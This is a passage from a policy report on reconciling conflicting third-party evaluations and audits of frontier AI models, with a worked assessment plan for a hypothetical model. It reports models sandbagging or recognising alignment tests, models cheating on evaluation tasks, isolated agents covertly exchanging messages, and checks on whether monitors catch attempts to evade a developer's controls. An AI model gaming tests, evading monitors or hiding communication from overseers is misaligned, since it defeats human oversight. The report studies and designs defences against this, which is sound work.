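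But waiting also has drawbacks. The Business Software Alliance wants California to rely on international standards, and points out that one international committee has already published more than 20 on AI. Such standards take years to write, and Illinois' first audits are due in 2028. Auditors will need working definitions of "substantially complied" by then, even if regulators have not agreed on one. If each firm develops its own privately, harmonising them later will mean persuading several firms and their clients to give up methods they have already paid for.

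The objections are weaker against sharing the parts of an audit that depend least on test methods. Regulators could accept a single check of whether a developer kept complete records, followed its approval process and gave its safety staff real authority, and still order their own tests of the model. The medical device regulators divided the work in roughly this way. A shared check would not have shown that Finch could solve 60% of the hacking tasks, but it could leave Alder's staff with more time to work with the people testing the model.

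## Assessment designs that reduce conflicting measurement

Regulators can avoid some duplicate work by sharing one check of a developer's records, but this doesn't resolve conflicts between assessors who judge different things, see different evidence, use different methods or depend on the company they assess. Each of these four sources of conflict was important in at least one of the seven cases, and each needs its own remedy.

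### Matching remedies to conflicts

Company ratings often conflict because the assessors measure different things, as do hospital ratings, and model tests and legal audits conflict for the same reason. SaferAI scored Meta's promises, while AI Lab Watch scored its practice. At OpenAI, conflict is most likely to come from different access, because METR gets the records of a whole training run and Apollo gets a selection. Different methods explain most of the gaps between benchmark scores, including those between government institutes. In Gujarat, the auditors and the people who rechecked their work measured the same thing in the same way, but their findings conflicted because the plants chose and paid the auditors.

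A remedy for one source of conflicting measurement may not fix another. Using identical tests would not have made Gujarat's auditors report honestly. If the institutes that tested Llama had been paid from a central pool, Singapore's software would still have read the model's answers the same way.

| Remedy | Source of conflict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written claims, divided among assessors | Target | Used elsewhere; on trial at OpenAI |
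| Shared evidence, separate judgments | Access | Used elsewhere (medical devices) |
| Anchor tests | Method | Tested on AI models, on a small scale |
| Scoring rules fixed in advance | Method | Used elsewhere (medical trials) |
| Standard reports | Target, access and method | Proposed, with some partial use |
| Levels of assurance | Access | Used elsewhere (accounting); proposed for AI |
| Joint statements of disagreement | Any that remains | Used elsewhere (courts) |
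| A named person who answers findings | Competing demands on the developer | Used elsewhere (transport safety) |
| Central choice and payment of assessors | Incentive | Tested in a randomised experiment (pollution audits) |

"Used elsewhere" is weaker than it sounds, because a procedure can survive for decades without anyone measuring whether it helps.

At an October 2024 workshop, many speakers called for standardised evaluations and shared terms (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). The Frontier Model Forum says that a lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare.

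### Written claims and shared evidence

A developer can prevent a lot of confusion by writing down its claims before any assessor starts work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design based on verifying or falsifying such claims. Its companion piece, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), sets out the four claims about subversion that Apollo is now assessing at OpenAI. It argues that developers can't safely continue building frontier models unless they can make all four with confidence.

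A claim has to be specific enough that a test could refute it. Suppose that Alder, the developer in the overlapping-laws example, has a new model called Wren. If Alder claims only that "Wren is safe", each assessor will decide for itself what to test. Alder could instead claim that Wren solves fewer than 10 of a set of 50 break-in tasks, with the best scaffold available and $500 of computing per task. The assessors would then know what to test and could see at once when they were testing different things.

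The claim should also make clear whether it concerns the model, a product built on it, or the product's effect on people. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a system to testing several agents adds sources of variance. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that results at one level may not carry over to another. They cite a METR trial in which AI tools made software developers slower, contrary to expectations. Tools could have that effect even if the model behind them scored high on a programming benchmark.

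In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should also make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. These include the assumptions that the developer has considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. A second assessor could then examine an assumption the first had accepted, which is often more useful than repeating the first assessor's tests.

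Operators of nuclear plants make structured arguments of this kind, called safety cases. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the November assessments complement its own. The assessors have not yet reported, so there is no evidence on whether dividing claims among them reduces conflict.

Assessors can also work from one body of evidence and reach separate judgments. The developer answers each factual question once and stores the answer, with the supporting records, where every approved assessor can read it. Medical device regulators do this with a shared audit report. The Future of Life Institute similarly gives all its experts the same evidence, but it doesn't publish their separate grades.

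When assessors rely on a shared file, whoever chooses its contents also determines which records none of them see. Sharing an index of all the records and letting each assessor draw its own sample would be safer. Apollo could then report what fraction of the transcripts from a training run it had not read, and METR could check whether the unread ones were unusual.

Security rules may limit this kind of sharing. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but if it applied to whole organisations and not just individuals, the small supply of assessors would quickly run out, and few of them could compare one developer's safeguards with another's.

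### Anchor tests and scoring rules

Anchor tests are identical tasks that every assessor runs in addition to its own tests. The government institutes' shared mathematics problems served as anchor tests and exposed differences in the institutes' software.

Small sets of anchor tasks reveal only large discrepancies between assessors. If two assessors get different results on a fifth of the tasks, they need about 76 tasks before a 10-point gap between their scores reaches two standard errors, and more than 300 for a 5-point gap. Running that many tasks is cheap for multiple-choice questions but expensive for agents. Chen and colleagues note that evaluating several agents on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

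OpenAI's May 2026 playbook comes close to an anchor test. It asks outsiders who test the abilities of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline in Codex, the company's programming tool, as a "common floor". This gives assessors the same scaffold but not the same tasks, so their scores could still differ because of the tasks.

The playbook's main recommendation is to match the scaffold to the claim:

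- To show what a model can do, assessors should use the strongest credible setup that a capable user might have.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared scaffold or a set chosen beforehand.
- To show that safeguards work, they should attack them as a determined opponent would.

This would prevent many apparent contradictions. If one assessor uses a standard scaffold to compare Wren with a rival and another tries to find Wren's limits, their scores should differ, and readers could see why from their reports. The playbook also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing programming agents. OpenAI has an interest in that choice, because a rival's model could lose points in OpenAI's tool for reasons unrelated to its ability, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did outside Anthropic's tool.

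Token budgets affect scores as much as scaffolds do. OpenAI cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the score applies only to that budget and isn't an upper limit on the model's ability.

Assessors should also agree on how to score before they see any results. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the runs in which the model cheated. METR's later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how it scored cheating. Assessors should write down in advance how they will treat cheating, refusals and broken tasks, and what score would refute the claim being tested.

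Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance because anyone who chooses the measure afterwards can choose a flattering one. Assessors can fix their scoring rules in advance for a similar reason, but a model may cheat in a way that nobody expected. The assessor should then report the scores under both the original and revised rules and explain the difference.

### Reports that readers can compare

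*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of six items that every evaluation report should include: who the assessors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. In the report, assessors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the evaluation's limitations.

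They then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. The average was 1.25 for what the assessors tested but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seven reports said something about access, none of them comprehensively. Three said something about selection or payment, all of them developers' own papers and none from METR, Apollo or the government institutes. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were, so a report that nobody had reviewed could still get full marks for review if it explained why.

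OpenAI's playbook has a different list, which includes the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and checks for problems such as cheating or leaked answers. It leaves out how the assessor was chosen and paid, and what access the developer refused. The AEF-1 standard helps fill this gap by covering time, payment and conflicts of interest. Readers would need all three kinds of information to work out why two assessors disagree. The playbook says in a footnote that it doesn't settle how to evaluate misaligned behaviour, which is the main subject of the embedded assessments that began six months later.

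One of its examples shows why full reporting matters. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Apollo reported both findings, whereas an assessor who published only the answers would have sounded reassuring and one who published only the reasoning would have sounded alarmed.

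Government bodies are working on similar guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out principles for all evaluators, including developers, so that others can compare and coordinate their results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, devotes its first substantive part to defining objectives and selecting evaluations. Staufer and colleagues show that reports omit a lot of context, but nobody has yet shown that adding it would help readers reconcile conflicting findings.

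Auditors could also label their reports with the assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader view of the company's risks. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

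If a level 1 audit finds nothing wrong and a level 2 audit finds a serious problem, the labels help explain the difference and suggest which result deserves more weight. Accountants make a similar distinction between a review and a full audit. But the AI levels combine how thoroughly auditors check information with how much of the company they cover, so a very thorough inspection of one monitoring system would be hard to place on the scale. The label should come with a description of what the auditor examined.

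The paper also recommends that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold. An expired finding about an older version of Wren would then not appear to contradict a new one.

### Published disagreement and a reply to every finding

Some disagreements will remain after all of these measures. English courts can tell opposing expert witnesses to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. Two assessors of an AI model could publish a similar statement alongside their reports, and add what evidence would change each side's mind. Readers would learn more from this than from an average of the two findings, and the developer would find it harder to quote only the finding it preferred.

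This works only if assessors are free to publish. Reuters reports, citing people with knowledge of the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over full reports. Anthropic says that evaluators it has previously worked with control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. Under that policy, a new assessor would need Anthropic's approval to publish a report that contradicts an established assessor's.

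Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. An agreement with several assessors could extend this right to explaining why they disagree.

The developer should also appoint one senior employee who must answer every finding in writing by a deadline. The employee could answer that the company has fixed the problem, disputes the finding with evidence, or accepts the risk for stated reasons. Similarly, the US transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board and say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all.

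Such replies would fill the gap in the Belfer Center's review, because researchers could tell whether a developer had quietly fixed a problem or neglected the warning about it. They would also help when two assessors want opposite changes, since the named employee would have to choose one and defend the choice. This employee could become the only person who feels responsible for the findings, so the engineers who own the affected system should write the first draft of each answer.

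The closest existing arrangement may be the "rapid feedback loops" that OpenAI describes with the American and British institutes. The institutes' work on ChatGPT Agent also shows why an assessor must be able to reopen a finding. CAISI at first thought the flaws it had found were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections blocked them, but after further analysis it found a way past those protections. If OpenAI had closed the matter after the first assessment, it might have left a serious vulnerability in place.

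### The price of uniformity

Common methods make findings easier to compare, but they also make assessors more likely to overlook the same flaws. If two assessors each miss a share $p$ of a model's flaws, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose two assessors each miss 30% of the problems. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that overlap rises to 19.5%, so the second assessor catches only about half as many additional problems as it would if the errors were independent.

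One way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for both assessors to be blind to about 17.6% of the flaws and to miss 15% of the rest independently. If every further assessor has the same blind spot, hiring more of them achieves almost nothing:

| Assessors | Flaws that all miss, independent errors | Flaws that all miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17.9% |
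| 4 | 0.8% | 17.7% |

A common method can still be worthwhile if it is much better than the methods assessors would otherwise use. Two independent assessors that each miss 30% of problems will both miss 9% of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, each can miss only about 16% for the joint rate to stay at 9%. The common method would therefore have to cut each assessor's misses by almost half to make up for the lost independence.

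These numbers are assumptions, but researchers could replace them with measurements by planting known flaws in a test system and recording which assessors found each one. A shared error of this kind has already occurred in the joint government exercises, where some test tasks referred to missing files.

Assessors should therefore use the same claims, the same reporting format and a few common anchor tests, but keep their own methods and ways of searching for flaws. Agreement between two assessors is much stronger evidence when their methods differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes a standard process and report structure, but would let auditors choose their own methods and define their own measures instead of only validating the company's.

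Developers have reasons to accept this. ITPro quotes OpenAI's aim of working with outsiders who have "diverse expertise and approaches". In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, so each company's models faced tests that its own staff had not designed. Including a few identical tasks in both sets of tests would have made the results easier to compare with little extra work.

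Common claims can also create a blind spot. If the list leaves out a danger, all the assessors may miss it, even if their methods are excellent. This is a serious problem because developers write the claims, and they can't list a danger that nobody has imagined. A list written in June 2026 might well have omitted the possibility that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents would find a way to exchange messages. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack that followed, admitted afterwards that he lacked "good approaches" for overseeing many agents at once, according to Mother Jones.

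The best protection is for each assessor to spend part of its time looking for problems outside the list. Suppose the claims cover 80% of Wren's serious flaws. If two independent assessors test only the claims, and each misses 30% of the flaws the claims cover, together they find 73% of all the serious flaws. If each also searches outside the list, it has less time for the claims and might miss 35% of the flaws they cover, but find 20% of the rest. Together they would then find 77%.

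With these figures, free search is worthwhile unless the claims cover more than about 92% of the serious flaws. Nobody can know the coverage in advance, and a developer that overestimates it will think free search is a waste of time. The objection therefore counts against a contract that limits assessors to common claims, but not against common claims themselves. METR has some freedom to search in its assessment at OpenAI, which starts from a training run.

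### A plan for one model and four assessors

Suppose that Alder plans to release Wren in 20 weeks and has four assessors: a hacking specialist, a government institute, a laboratory that studies alignment, and an audit firm. Ideally, an independent body chooses and pays them, as in the Gujarat experiment. Alder makes five claims, and each has one assessor in the lead and another that checks part of the work:

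| Claim | Lead | Check | Main access | Anchor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren solves fewer than 20% of 50 break-in tasks | Hacking specialist | Institute | A version that doesn't refuse | The 50 tasks |
| Users can't get serious help with biological weapons | Institute | Hacking specialist | The version for release | 100 identical requests |
| Wren has not tried to get round Alder's controls | Alignment laboratory | Institute | Index of training and internal use | 500 transcripts that both read |
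| Alder's monitors would catch such an attempt | Hacking specialist | Alignment laboratory | Monitoring system and the staff who run it | 40 planted attempts |
| Alder followed its safety framework | Audit firm | Alignment laboratory | Decision records and interviews | Five written cases |

The alignment laboratory leads the assessment of whether Wren has tried to get around the controls, but not the assessment of whether monitors would notice an attempt. If the laboratory found no attempts, the value of that finding would depend on how well the monitors detect them, so the laboratory would have a stake in the second assessment's result.

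The five written cases are anchor tests for auditing. Each describes a change to a model, such as giving it better tools without further training. The audit firm and the alignment laboratory each decide whether Alder's framework requires new tests after that change. If their answers differ, the framework is probably too vague.

Each assessor also reserves a fifth of its time for open-ended search. The timetable begins during training because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, a model can do damage inside the company long before release.

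| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Alder states its claims and assumptions; assessors add to them and agree on scoring rules |
| 3–4 | Assessors run the anchor tests on an early version of Wren and fix software problems |
| 5–13 | Assessors work separately, without seeing one another's findings |
| 14–15 | They repeat the anchor tests on the near-final version and exchange findings |
| 16–17 | They investigate conflicts |
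| 18–19 | Alder answers every finding and decides whether to release Wren |
| 20 | Assessors publish their reports and any joint statement; Alder publishes its answers |

The assessors work separately for nine weeks, more than twice the 20 business days in AEF-1's guidance. They compare their software before this period, which removes accidental differences in setup. They compare findings only afterward, so that the first alarming result from one assessor does not determine what the others investigate.

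Suppose that on the near-final version the hacking specialist reports 17 successes in the 50 tasks, or 34%, and the institute reports 7, or 14%. The specialist's result refutes Alder's claim and the institute's supports it. The assessors take these steps:

1. **Check that they tested the same thing.** They confirm that both used the same version of Wren, with the refusals removed and the same budget.
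2. **Check for chance.** Both solved 5 of the tasks, the specialist alone solved 12 and the institute alone solved 2. The gap of 20 points has a standard error of 6.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
3. **Swap setups.** Each repeats the 14 disputed tasks with the other's scaffold. If the institute now solves most of the tasks that it failed, the scaffold explains the gap.
4. **Apply the scoring rule.** The rule excludes cheating. If 3 of the specialist's successes came from a flaw in the scoring program, 14 remain. That is 28%, and the claim is false because it referred to the best available scaffold. If 8 were cheating, only 9 would remain (18%), and the claim would stand.
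5. **Publish what remains.** The assessors may still disagree about whether one borderline run was cheating. They say so in a joint statement and show how the result changes under each reading.
6. **Get an answer.** Alder's named employee responds in writing. Alder might strengthen Wren's safeguards, delay the release or withdraw the claim.

In the fourth step, the institute's lower score does not count in Alder's favour. Averaging the two scores would give 24%, which describes neither setup's result.

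The plan also has to protect Alder's own testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can complement but not replace a developer's internal safety work, and Alder's engineers know things about Wren that an outsider could take months to learn. Time they spend helping assessors is time away from that work. Suppose 20 people work on safety, which gives Alder 16,000 hours over the 20 weeks. If each of the four assessors needs 500 hours of their help, the total is 2,000 hours, an eighth of the team's time. If half of each assessor's questions are the same as the others', Alder can answer those once, through a joint briefing and a shared file, which cuts the total to 1,250 hours.

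Alder should agree on a limit for these hours before the assessors arrive. When demand reaches that limit, the assessors should first drop duplicate requests, then some of the secondary checks. They should keep free search, because it may be the only work that covers a danger missing from the list.

Alder's staff should finish their own tests and record the results before they see the assessors' findings. This gives them a reason to look hard for flaws, and it shows which flaws only the assessors found. It also prevents the company from replacing its own tests with an assessor's.

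From two months before the assessment until two months after it, Alder should count how many safety tests its staff start without an outside request and how many they finish. The audit firm could check the records, but nobody should make the count a target, because staff could raise it by starting trivial tests.

Small changes in the count mean little. If staff normally start 12 tests a month, a month with 9 is well within ordinary variation. A fall to 5 or 6 that lasts for two months is more worrying. Alder should then ask the staff what they have stopped doing and reduce the assessors' demands on them. If the count doesn't recover after the assessors leave, Alder should find out why before it begins another round.
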